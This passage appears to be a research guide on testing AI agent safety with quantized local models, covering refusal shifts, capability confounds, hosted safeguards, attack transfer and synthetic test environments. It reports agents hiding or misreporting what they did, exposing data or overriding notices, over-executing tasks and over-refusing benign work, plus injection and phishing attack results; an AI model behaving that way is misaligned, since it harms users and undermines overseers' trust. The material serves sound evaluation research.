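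The table shows that bits per weight alone don't predict how much a build changes a model. The default build and AWQ both use 4.50 bits, but only the default build changed Llama-3.2-3B significantly. Q4_K_M uses 5.00 bits and left Qwen2.5-3B roughly unchanged. The default method with groups of 32 weights also uses 5.00 bits, but it raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance in the prefilled test by 4.1 points.

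General quality was no better a guide to whether a build's behavior had shifted. MXFP4 predicted ordinary text worst of the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B in the table, but its behavior did not shift in the prefilled test. The Llama-3.2-3B build with half the usual errors predicted text almost as well as the original but was already 5.8 points less compliant.

A likely reason is that quality scores average over many words, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply. An error can leave the average unchanged and still change whether the model refuses in borderline cases. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to damage predictions on the same pieces of ordinary text, with an average correlation of 0.82. Refusals show no such agreement across Kaya's builds.

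*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) also found that a model can keep its quality while refusing much less often, in a wider comparison of 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds followed this pattern. A GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.5 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. No Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points, as scored by the study's language-model judge.

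Measurements of a model's internals have not yet replaced tests of its behaviour. Researchers have identified a direction in a model's activations that is closely tied to refusal. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in builds that had stopped refusing, and Kaya saw activations move along it in builds whose behaviour stayed the same. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model's activations register danger before it starts its reply. This method could help distinguish a build that no longer detects a harmful request from one that detects it and complies anyway, but a researcher would still have to test what the build does.

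### Audits that disagree

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports the most reassuring results, from tests of nine models at three precisions and six temperatures. Quantizing to 4 bits left the success rate of attacks the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest to begin with, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures caused more instability than quantization did, and neither systematically worsened the effect of the other.

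In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every quantization method they tried weakened safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. When attacks also changed the sampling settings, they succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original Llama model and 42.4% against its 4-bit AWQ build, so quantization accounts for a rise of about 13 points. The original's rate without those changes was 0.3%, so comparing that figure with 42.4% overstates the effect of quantization. Some of the other methods in the study retrain the model while quantizing it. Attacks succeeded far more often when the training examples were harmful, but the examples themselves caused part of that increase.

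In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six models and counted how often a 4-bit build complied where the original had refused. This "erosion" ranged from 2% to 10%, and they conclude that compression systematically degrades safeguards. But they also report that 21 decisions changed in total with Llama-3.2-1B. Only 5 of these went from refusal to compliance, which implies that the other 16 went the other way. By the same subtraction, total refusals fell in only one of the six models, Gemma-2-2B. Their keyword detector counts any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so these counts are rough.

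Some disagreements remain after allowing for such problems. Kadadekar found that an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance with an AWQ build of the same model. They used different prompts and files. If refusals depend on a build's particular rounding errors, each result may be correct for the build tested. Q4_K_M did well in both studies, but the evidence covers few models and doesn't explain why.

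### What quantization does to tool use

The audits above measure refusals in chat. Evidence about quantized agents comes mostly from ordinary tasks, which test competence but not whether the agent avoids harm. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the earlier benchmark *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

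A local copy can score about as well as the original model while working very differently. Mehboob and colleagues gave coding agents 115 competition problems and let them run and revise their programs. None of the 4-bit versions lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But over three runs, the original Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with the help of code execution, while its AWQ version solved none without running code and 25 with the help of code execution.

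In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain how an agent's score can stay level while its errors multiply. They tested customer-service agents in simulated shops and telephone companies. In the telephone tasks, Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 66.7% of episodes at full precision and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes that the original also made, but less often. The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap in success rate between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

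Only two of their ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise in errors. Qwen-3.6 models, which already rarely called missing tools, were unaffected, and 8-bit weights caused no clear harm. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), however, reports 3.5 times as many retries at 8 bits and a sharp fall in success on a research task. That study rounded the activations as well as the weights, so the two results are not directly comparable.

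The extra errors matter for safety research because errors may be harder to undo in live systems than in a benchmark. If the expense assistant calls a tool that does not exist, it gets an error message and can try again, but trying again won't recover money it has sent to the wrong account. Errors can also set off unsafe behaviour, as they did in Jha and colleagues' runs. A quantized agent that makes more errors might therefore misbehave more often, but the studies of tool use above did not measure this.

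### Comparing a build with its original

A researcher who wants to apply local results to the original model needs to test both versions. Both should receive the same prompts and use the same template, runtime, context length and sampling settings. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token IDs rather than text, so the runtime could not format them differently. For an agent, the harness and the starting state of its tools also have to match.

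Published scores are a poor substitute for running the original model. *NariQ* (2026) compares its own low-bit files with other people's, but the outside results came from a different harness, with at least three attempts per task instead of one. The paper expresses each score relative to the original model in the same harness, but acknowledges that this does not remove the difference. Comparing different models has a similar weakness. *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of robot control, ran GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet through their providers, Qwen3 Coder at 4 bits and DeepSeek V3.1 at 2 bits. The 2-bit DeepSeek build had a 75.5% success rate on one task, but the experiment cannot show how the original would have done.

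Researchers can use an 8-bit build as a control to measure how many labels change when the weights barely change. They can also repeat the original run, since some runtimes produce varying outputs even at a temperature of zero. Jang and colleagues saw the average score move by about 1.5 points between two such runs. If the real agent will use a higher temperature, researchers should also run each prompt several times.

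The analysis should report the changes in each direction and the net change. Human labels are most valuable where the automated judge labels the two builds differently, but people should also check some cases where the labels match. Kaya's hand labels showed that the judge had missed many harmful replies. The tests also need harmless prompts, or a build that refuses everything will look safe. For agents, the logs should include invalid tool calls, retries and successes under a stricter limit on errors. The report should also give the configuration, as *System 1 agents* (2026) does with the llama.cpp build number, random seed, token limit and parser for its tests.

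This work is feasible for small models. Kaya ran the whole study in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The original version of a larger model may not fit on the researcher's machine, which is often why it was quantized. Renting a bigger computer for the comparison solves this. Using a hosted version of the model is less satisfactory because the provider may use different settings and may have quantized the model too. Jang and colleagues describe weight quantization as the default way to serve language models at scale.

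If the comparison is impossible, an 8-bit build is a more cautious choice than a 4-bit one, but not a guarantee. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, but Chen and colleagues found that 8-bit AWQ weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat almost as much as 4-bit AWQ.

### When the local build is the product

Sometimes the local build is what people use. If a company ships the expense assistant as a 4-bit model on its employees' phones, a researcher who tests that file with the same template, runtime and settings is testing the deployed model itself. The 16-bit model is then the stand-in, and its good safety scores may not apply to the phones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend repeating security tests after every change to precision, structure or training. Testing the 4-bit model is enough to find out whether the assistant pays fraudulent claims, though a comparison with the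 16-bit model could show whether quantization caused the failure.

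## How small models and missing safeguards change results

Suppose a researcher sends the expense assistant 50 fraudulent invoices and it pays none of them. The assistant may have spotted the fraud, or the finance system may have blocked the payments. But the assistant might also refuse honest invoices, or it may not have worked out how to make a payment. When a lack of skill is mistaken for safety, the result has a *capability confound*.

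Small local models fail at more tasks than larger models do, which can make an agent look safer in a local test than the product it represents. They also run without the protections that a provider puts around a hosted model, which can make the agent look more dangerous.

### Records that tell the explanations apart

| Why no harm occurred | What the logs should show | What a comparison should show |
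|---|---|---|
| The agent chose safely | It reached the decision and declined, asked someone or took a safe route | It completes a harmless version of the task |
| A defence stopped it | It tried the harmful action and the defence blocked the attempt | The harm returns without the defence |
| It refuses too much | Refusals for reasons unrelated to any real harm | It also refuses the harmless version |
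| It could not do the task | Wrong addresses, invalid tool calls, or time running out | It also fails the harmless version, without refusing |

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave harmful instructions to six models running in the OpenClaw harness on a real Ubuntu system, then compared each final reply with the state of the computer. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the model, the agent had carried out the operation but did not admit it in its reply. The paper describes these replies as refusals, but its labelling rule also covers replies in which the agent agreed to the request without confirming completion. In another 4.6% to 6.0%, the agent claimed to have done something it had not.

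Refusals in chat are also a poor guide to how a model will use tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse an unsafe request in text but still make the corresponding tool call. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat.

A local grader can also add false zeros. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as judges of psychological safety in chatbot conversations, and six were unusable. Some could not keep to the required answer format, and others gave nearly everything a high score. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 caught none of the safety failures. These were chats rather than agent runs, but a researcher who runs the whole experiment on one machine may well use a similar judge.

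### Three conditions in *Optional Traps*

In *Optional Traps*, a small single-author preprint, Ghifiardi tested one mock service with one planted weakness. The study is a good example because the usual comparison of results with and without the defence would have been misleading.

The service holds invented records and releases them only to a client with a valid key. In the baseline condition, a debug page meant for developers leaks a real key. In the hardened condition, the page is gone. In the defended condition, the page returns a fake key, and the gateway in front of the service cuts off any client that uses that key. Ghifiardi ran 20 trials. Each trial had one session per condition, and all three sessions used the same task and random seed. A local model with 4 billion parameters had eight requests and 90 seconds per session to export the records.

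| Condition | Debug page | Records exported | Agent cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | Returns a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Without the middle row, the fake key would look like a complete success. The agent stole the records in every baseline trial and in none of the trials against the defended service. The exact McNemar test, which Kaya also used, gives a probability of about two in a million for a split this one-sided if the two conditions were equally easy to attack.

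The conclusion changes in the hardened condition, where removing the page stopped every theft without a decoy, so prevention can't be credited to the decoy. The decoy did add detection, since the gateway identified and cut off the agent in 19 of the 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the fake key but sent the service a different invalid key, then used its remaining turns on a page that did not exist.

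Hardening had already brought the count to zero, so the comparison can't show whether decoys help with prevention. Measuring a preventive effect would require a hardened service that the agent still sometimes gets past, which probably means a stronger model or a second weakness.

The baseline also tests the model's competence. The model used a leaked key successfully in all 20 sessions, so it could export records when it had one. But Ghifiardi told the agent the relevant addresses in advance, so we can infer little from this success about whether it could have found another way in.

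He also tested the gateway in a way that didn't depend on any model's skill. On a rented cloud server, a script deliberately gave the attacking client a valid key. The service accepted the key before the client triggered an alarm and rejected it afterwards, which only the defence can explain. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

### Zero thefts without a working defence

Other zeros in *Optional Traps* occurred because the model wasn't capable enough to complete the attack. In an early test, a model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked the leaky service once without decoys and once with each of two decoy set-ups. It stole the records only in the two sessions with decoys. According to the log, the agent found the real key in all three sessions, but in the one without decoys it kept requesting the wrong export address until its 180 seconds ran out. The results could therefore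 be misread as showing that decoys helped the attacker.

Ghifiardi later ran groups of attacking agents against the service, alongside one legitimate agent. The time limit decided the outcome of one run, as described earlier. In another, the gateway cut off three of the five attackers, and no agent stole any records. But all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist, so none could have succeeded even against an undefended service. One agent also lost 19 of its 40 calls to a check in the harness itself. The legitimate agent never exported anything either, even though the gateway had not cut it off.

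### Harmless versions of dangerous tasks

Ghifiardi could diagnose these failures because he kept detailed logs. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a comparison into the test by pairing each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a *capability twin*, a version with the same workflow but no trap. For example, one risky task is to merge code that a mandatory check has rejected. In its twin, the code passes the check. For the expense assistant, the twin of a fraudulent invoice would be a genuine one with the same layout.

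Feng and colleagues ran every task and its twin four times each. They scored an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin it completed in all four runs. They counted a task as compromised if the agent caused harm in at least one of the four risky runs. They used software to check files, server logs and program behaviour to determine what had happened.

The "at least one in four" rule produces higher rates than single runs would. An agent with a 20% chance of causing harm in each independent run would do so at least once in four runs 59% of the time. Models are also scored on different sets of tasks. In the simplest harness, the small model Qwen3.5-4B qualified on about 132 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on about 202, so the small model's score leaves out many tasks that were hard for it. A model may also fail a twin because it refused needlessly, not because it was unable to do the task, and the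 software cannot distinguish the two.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied single decisions by agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 risky moments from real app sessions, such as a screen that demands payment before a download, and asked each agent for its next action. The action could be safe, unsafe or useless. The percentages below come from the 684 moments they could score automatically.

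| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 |

AutoGLM looks almost as safe as Claude on unsafe actions alone, but it took the safe action only a third as often. GELab-Zero has fewer than half as many parameters as AutoGLM and took unsafe actions more than four times as often, so small models don't reliably look harmless.

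Tang and colleagues also made capable models less capable on purpose by withholding the screenshots in 200 cases. The average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Unsafe actions fell because the models could not see what they were doing, not because they had become more cautious.

The "nothing useful" category may include sensible actions that the annotators did not anticipate. Tang and colleagues found 98 cases in which the agent asked the user for help instead of taking the expected safe action. Counting those cases as safe raised each agent's safe rate by at most 4.8 points.

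### Low unsafe rates from refusal

Large hosted models can also produce misleading zeros. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. The benchmark has 20 ordinary tasks and 24 that tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as sending confidential files to an outsider. On those 24, an agent scores below zero for causing harm, zero for doing nothing and up to one for completing the work safely. The study covered 7,224 runs across 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions.

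In OpenClaw without extra instructions, the models completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of the risky runs. Between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. The researchers then added a guide to each service and a prompt with ten rules, five of them about safety. The success rate rose to between 39% and 63%, and the unsafe rate rose to between 7% and 23%. The unsafe rate had been low at first because the agents lacked the information they needed to use the services.

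GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate after the change, at 7%, partly because it over-refused. In OpenClaw, it refused 39 runs across 21 tasks after the mock service displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, but it continued despite the same warning in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The refusals were a reaction to the test environment, since a real mail service would not normally show that warning.

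Li and colleagues also report how often an agent completes a risky task safely, which exposes this kind of result. GPT-5.4 did so in 41% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48%. Gemini's unsafe rate was slightly higher, at 10%, so it is hard to call GPT-5.4 the more careful of the two. The margins of error are wide because there were only 24 risky tasks, and no difference between the five leading models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

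Refusals are even harder to tell apart from failures in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 harmless answers in Chinese or Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger open-weight models and closed models, the share of genuine refusals was 70.4% to 90.9%. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a refusal only when the model declines because of harm, but acknowledges that its rates may depend on that definition.

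### Official models and altered ones

Comparing a model with a version whose refusals have been weakened is a natural way to test safety training, but it raises the same problem. David and Gervais, whose Gemma results appeared earlier, set four conditions for blaming safety training for poor security work. The altered model had to succeed more often than the official one. The official model had to refuse more or omit more necessary security steps. Its failures had to occur at those steps rather than in ordinary planning or tool use. Finally, the two models had to show no similar gap on ordinary coding tasks.

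The saved runs comprise 1,500 on security tasks and 800 on ordinary ones. The Gemma pairs failed the last condition. Judging from the logs, the gap may have a different cause. Both 31B models read the relevant files and neither refused, but the altered model named the expected part of the code in 81% of its runs, compared with 41% for the official one.

The harness affected the size of the gap. Under strict rules for tool calls, official models often listed the same files over and over. David and Gervais switched to a harness that repaired some of these errors. On a ten-task subset, the switch raised the altered 31B model's successes from 5 to 10 out of 50, while the official model stayed at zero.

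The 31B models took no unsafe actions, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. None of the Gemma models completed a task that required proving a software flaw could be triggered, and such tasks give an agent the most opportunity to do damage. A model that fails its tasks can still act unsafely. The altered Llama model completed none of its 150 security runs, but it took an unsafe action in 3.3% of them.

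### How far local models trail the frontier

The gap in capability between a downloadable model and the *frontier*, the most capable models available, depends on the task. The table shows Feng and colleagues' results with one simple harness, Mini-SWE-agent. They ran the first three models on their own hardware and used the rest through APIs, although the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are also available to download.

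| Model | Harmless twins completed (%) | Risk tasks compromised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.3 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.5 | 47.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.2 | 28.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.6 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6 | 60.8 |

On the harmless tasks, the two large open-weight models scored within three points of GPT-5.6 Sol. The better 27-billion-parameter model scored about six points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36 points below it. A 27-billion-parameter model quantized to 4.5 bits per weight needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights, so it can fit on a high-end gaming card. But Feng and colleagues used 80-gigabyte data-centre cards, and a quantized copy might not score the same.

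These figures probably understate the gap on harder tasks. Feng and colleagues adjusted most tasks until Qwen3.5-4B could complete the harmless twin, so the strongest models could not score much higher on the twins. They also did not test newer hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra. On ordinary phone tasks, the three small agents in the earlier table succeeded 26.7% to 48.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

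The models rank differently in the safety column. Qwen3.8-27B caused harm on about half as many of its eligible tasks as Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size, and on fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also found no consistent divide between open and closed models across 12 agents. The open-weight Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate of successful attacks, but the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash was also in the high group, and GLM-5.1 did better than several closed models. Researchers therefore can't correct a local result by assuming hosted models are safer by a fixed amount.

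### What a hosted product adds

Even if the local model were as capable as the hosted one, it would lack several layers of the product:

- Filters check prompts and replies, often with a separate model, and can block a request before the main model acts on it.
- Monitoring looks across many requests and sessions, so it can reveal a pattern that no single message would, though sometimes only after the damage.
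- The product's system prompt sets rules, describes the tools and may tell the agent when to ask for permission.
- Account controls determine who can use which features and how much, and let the provider suspend a user.

The blocked account in Jha and colleagues' trial is an example of the last two kinds of provider intervention, detection and suspension. A local copy of a model would have kept reading files until the harness stopped it.

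An experiment that calls a hosted model through an API may not include every safeguard. The provider may apply its filters and account controls, but the researcher chooses the system prompt and permission checks. Feng and colleagues used the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, but turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox. They warn that the rates they report apply to those settings, not to the products with strong safeguards on.

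Safeguards also vary between harnesses. In the ClawsBench tests, OpenClaw allowed only six shell commands by default, while Gemini CLI, Google's harness, was more permissive when its checks failed. With the service guides but without the ten rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 18% of risky runs in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. Adding the rules reduced the Gemini CLI rate to 33%. The OpenClaw rate rose to 23%, a change small enough to be noise.

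A system prompt can even backfire. One of the ten rules told agents to reject instructions in documents that were meant to override the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a legal notice that forbade changes to some contracts, treated it as such an instruction, and changed all five contracts.

### Errors in either direction

A local test without the provider's filters usually overstates how often the product would fail. If the provider would have blocked a fraudulent invoice before the expense assistant read it, a local run will count a payment that would never happen in the product. Weak safety training has the same effect, so Qwen3.5-4B's 97.7% result would poorly predict how an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8 would do.

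But products also add features that raise the risk. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, yet its rate of compromised tasks rose from 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent to 77.0% in Codex. Feng and colleagues point to Codex's system prompt, which urges the agent to keep working until it has solved the problem. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered stopping. It then reasoned that the harness did not allow it to ask for confirmation and published the change, although it stopped in another run with the same instructions.

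More capable agents can also cause harm that a small model would never manage. In ClawsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to clean up a mailbox once and created more than 23 permanent filters. *LiveClawBench* (2026) reports similar over-execution, with agents gathering too much information or changing files they should leave alone. The most capable model it tested, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety, compared with 59.5 for GLM-5.1, though on only 12 cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) attributes Claude Opus 4.7's characteristic failures to over-capability. A more capable expense assistant might find a missing receipt by searching an employee's private mail, whereas a weaker one would just report that the receipt was missing.

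In a test of a defence, a small model playing the attacker can make the defence look stronger than it is by failing for unrelated reasons, while one playing the legitimate user can make the defence look indiscriminate by triggering it by mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used a fake one it found on the debug page, so the gateway cut it off. A better model might have used its own key. A single run is not enough to tell how common this mistake is.

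### Whether attacks carry over to hosted models

The most direct way to test whether attacks developed on a local open-weight model threaten a product is to run the successful ones against the product's hosted model and count how many still work.

*V3AST-Bench* comes close to this design, although its purpose was different. While building the benchmark, Feng and colleagues revised tasks to get Qwen3.5-4B to cause harm in Mini-SWE-agent. In the same harness, those tasks later compromised GPT-5.5 on 68.4% of eligible tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 65.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28.7%. Many traps tuned on a tiny local model therefore also worked on other models, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was less than half that for Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-4B's own rate was 97.7%, partly because the researchers had picked tasks on which it failed.

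The difference between models also depends on the kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-v3.2, an open-weight model, with the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Undisguised harmful instructions succeeded in 71.5% of cases with DeepSeek and 40.6% with Claude. Attacks placed in material the agent read while working raised the success rate substantially for both models. Giving the agent a false pretext raised DeepSeek's rate moderately but lowered Claude's. A researcher who tested pretexts only on DeepSeek and assumed the result held for Claude would have wrongly concluded that they make Claude more vulnerable.

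Patterns can also change between model generations. In ten of the eleven models that Feng and colleagues tested, harmful content in the environment succeeded more often than a harmful request from the user. In Claude Opus 4.8, the user's request succeeded slightly more often. The two kinds of attack used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and asked whether attacks on a language model still work once it becomes an agent. About two in five of the attacks they catalogued carried over unchanged or grew stronger. About half were specific to agents, so tests of a local chat model would miss them. Nearly all the papers they reviewed used GPT models, so much of the literature already concerns hosted models rather than local ones.

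A failed attack on a small model is even harder to extrapolate to more capable models than a successful one. *V3AST-Bench* kept a task that did not compromise Qwen3.5-4B only if there was a documented reason to do so. This rule helped remove tasks with broken or unreachable traps, but it could also discard tasks with dangers that only a more capable agent would get far enough to encounter.

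## How synthetic identities, records and services are built

An agent's test environment can distort a result as much as its model can. When researchers invent the staff, records and services, they also determine which failures they can observe. For example, the expense assistant can overlook an out-of-date approval limit only if someone has put one in the test company.

### A test company, step by step

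Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the assistant pays false claims or gives away bank details. The assistant needs an employer, so the researcher invents Harrow Lane, a tool-hire firm with 12 staff.

The first step is to invent the people, each with a name, an email address, a job, a manager and a start date. Their situations should differ in ways that matter to the test. For example, one manager might be on leave while a deputy signs for her, and a former employee might still have an account.

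The researcher then writes a permission table, which sets out what each account can do. Part of Harrow Lane's might look like this:

| Account | Submits claims for | Approves up to | Reads bank details of | Changes bank details of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Brandt, engineer | Herself | Nothing | Herself | Herself |
| Joel Okafor, her manager | Himself | €1,000 | Himself | Himself |
| Mira Sandhu, finance officer | Herself | €10,000 | Everyone | Herself |
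| Expense assistant | Any employee who asks | Nothing | The employee claiming | Nobody |

The test's finance system has to enforce this table. If the rules appear only in the assistant's prompt, the test can show whether the assistant obeys them, but the system will let through payments that real software would block.

The researcher then issues new passwords, keys and account numbers for each run. A leaked value therefore identifies the run it came from, and an agent can't succeed with a password left over from an earlier session. Random values would make a run hard to repeat, so a program can derive them from a recorded seed and the run number. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents give passwords to fake websites, uses one fixed seed, so anyone can regenerate the same scenarios. Every invented credential also starts with a recognisable prefix.

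Mailboxes and records are easiest to build from events. If Ana travels to Lyon on 3 March, for example, the trip produces a calendar entry, a train booking, a hotel receipt for €240, an email to the assistant and a line in the accounts. A language model can write the text, but the dates and amounts should come from the same event. If the model invents each document separately, the hotel may be in a city Ana never visited, and the assistant could reject an honest expense claim for a reason the researcher never intended.

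The researcher also plants secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a password in an old email or the number of a closed bank account. Each one appears in a single place, so if it turns up in an outgoing message, the researcher knows where the agent found it. If the agent tries to log in with one, the service records the attempt, as Ghifiardi's gateway did with its fake key. A search for the exact value will miss a secret that the agent has encoded or paraphrased.

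Finally, the services write a *ground-truth log* of every request, with the account, the time, the content and the result. The agent must not be able to edit it. Ahmed and colleagues log each form that an agent submits and compare a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) with the invented user's data. The researcher also keeps an answer key that lists the false claims and the valid approvals. After each run, a script restores the company to its starting state so that one run's payments don't appear in the next run's records.

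### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

An invented email address may belong to a real person. Someone could already own harrowlane.com, the obvious web address for Harrow Lane, or could register it next month.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards in a series called RFCs, has set some names aside for this purpose. RFC 2606 reserves the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. Nobody can register a name under them, so harrowlane.example can't belong to a stranger. RFC 6761 specifies how software should treat such names, for instance that a lookup of any name ending in .invalid should fail. RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, but that address has a working web page, so a request to it can leave the test network.

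RFC 5737 does the same for numerical addresses. It reserves three blocks of 256 addresses, beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113, for documentation, so no public website should have one. One of the fake login pages in *CredLeakBench* uses 203.0.113.122. Addresses that begin with 10, however, are for private networks, so an agent that tries one may reach a printer or server in the researcher's own building.

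These reservations only help if the surrounding software follows them, so they don't replace isolation. Ahmed and colleagues also serve every page from the test computer's loopback address, so the traffic never leaves the machine.

A model may infer from reserved names that it is in a test, since no real company uses them. Researchers who choose ordinary names instead need a *collision check*. They should look up the domain's registration, search for the company name and check for accounts with the same name on any service the agent can reach. At least one experiment has gone wrong because a fictional company's name matched a real domain, so researchers should repeat the check before each round of tests or buy the domain themselves. Personal names need a looser check. Many real people may share the name of a fictional Ana Brandt, but it would be a problem if one of them were also an engineer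 at a tool-hire firm in the same town.

### Invented passwords and fake login pages

For *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed and colleagues built 15 fictional services, including banks and health providers, and gave each agent a vault containing an invented user's passwords, identity records, and financial and medical details. A fake login page differs from the genuine one in one of eight ways, such as a misspelled name, a wrong domain ending or a missing encrypted connection. Each phishing case in the two main settings has a matching legitimate case with the same service, kind of request and security advice.

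In the *directed* setting, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in. In the *autonomous* setting, the user only asks it to sort an inbox. In the *recovery* setting, the phishing email concerns a task that really needs doing, and the agent can find the genuine address in its vault or in an older email. The table gives percentages for five of the seven models.

| Model | Directed: leaked data | Directed: left genuine login undone | Autonomous: leaked data | Autonomous: left genuine request undone | Recovered safely |
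|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 13.5 |

Without the legitimate twins, Claude Opus 4.8 would look almost perfect at sorting an inbox, but it also left 88.3% of genuine requests undone. "False refusal", Ahmed and colleagues' term for this, is too harsh because it covers any run in which the agent submits no form, and in this setting nobody had asked the agent to log in to anything. An agent that pointed out an unpaid bill and waited for instructions would count as refusing. In the recovery tests, Opus 4.8 flagged the request in 722 of 768 phishing cases, and many users would prefer a flag to a login they hadn't requested.

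The log records which page received the data, so an average leak rate can be broken down by type of page. When the user asked for a login and the only warning sign was an unencrypted connection, every model leaked data in 81% to 94% of cases. Those pages had the correct company name in their address, so the password would have gone to the right company, but over a connection that others could read. This is a different failure from sending it to an attacker's site. Without these cases, the directed leak rate falls from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8. The connection was also only simulated, so the agent saw "http" in the address but had no real browser that might have warned it or switched to encryption.

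The paired cases are most useful for judging defences. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domains and told it to compare them with the page's address before logging in. Its directed leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of genuine logins it left undone fell from 25.0% to 1.6%, so the instruction did not work by making the agent refuse everything. Telling the agent to be wary often did make it refuse genuine logins. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the link first, its leak rate was 50.5 percentage points lower than with a neutral request, but it completed 46.9 percentage points fewer genuine logins.

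### Two thousand invented emails

Synthetic records also let a researcher change one thing at a time. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tests how much an email agent's standing instructions affect its ability to spot phishing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text of 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. The phishing emails contained real links from public lists of phishing sites. Using real links was safe because the models only read each message and answered whether to proceed or block it, whereas an agent with a browser could have visited the sites.

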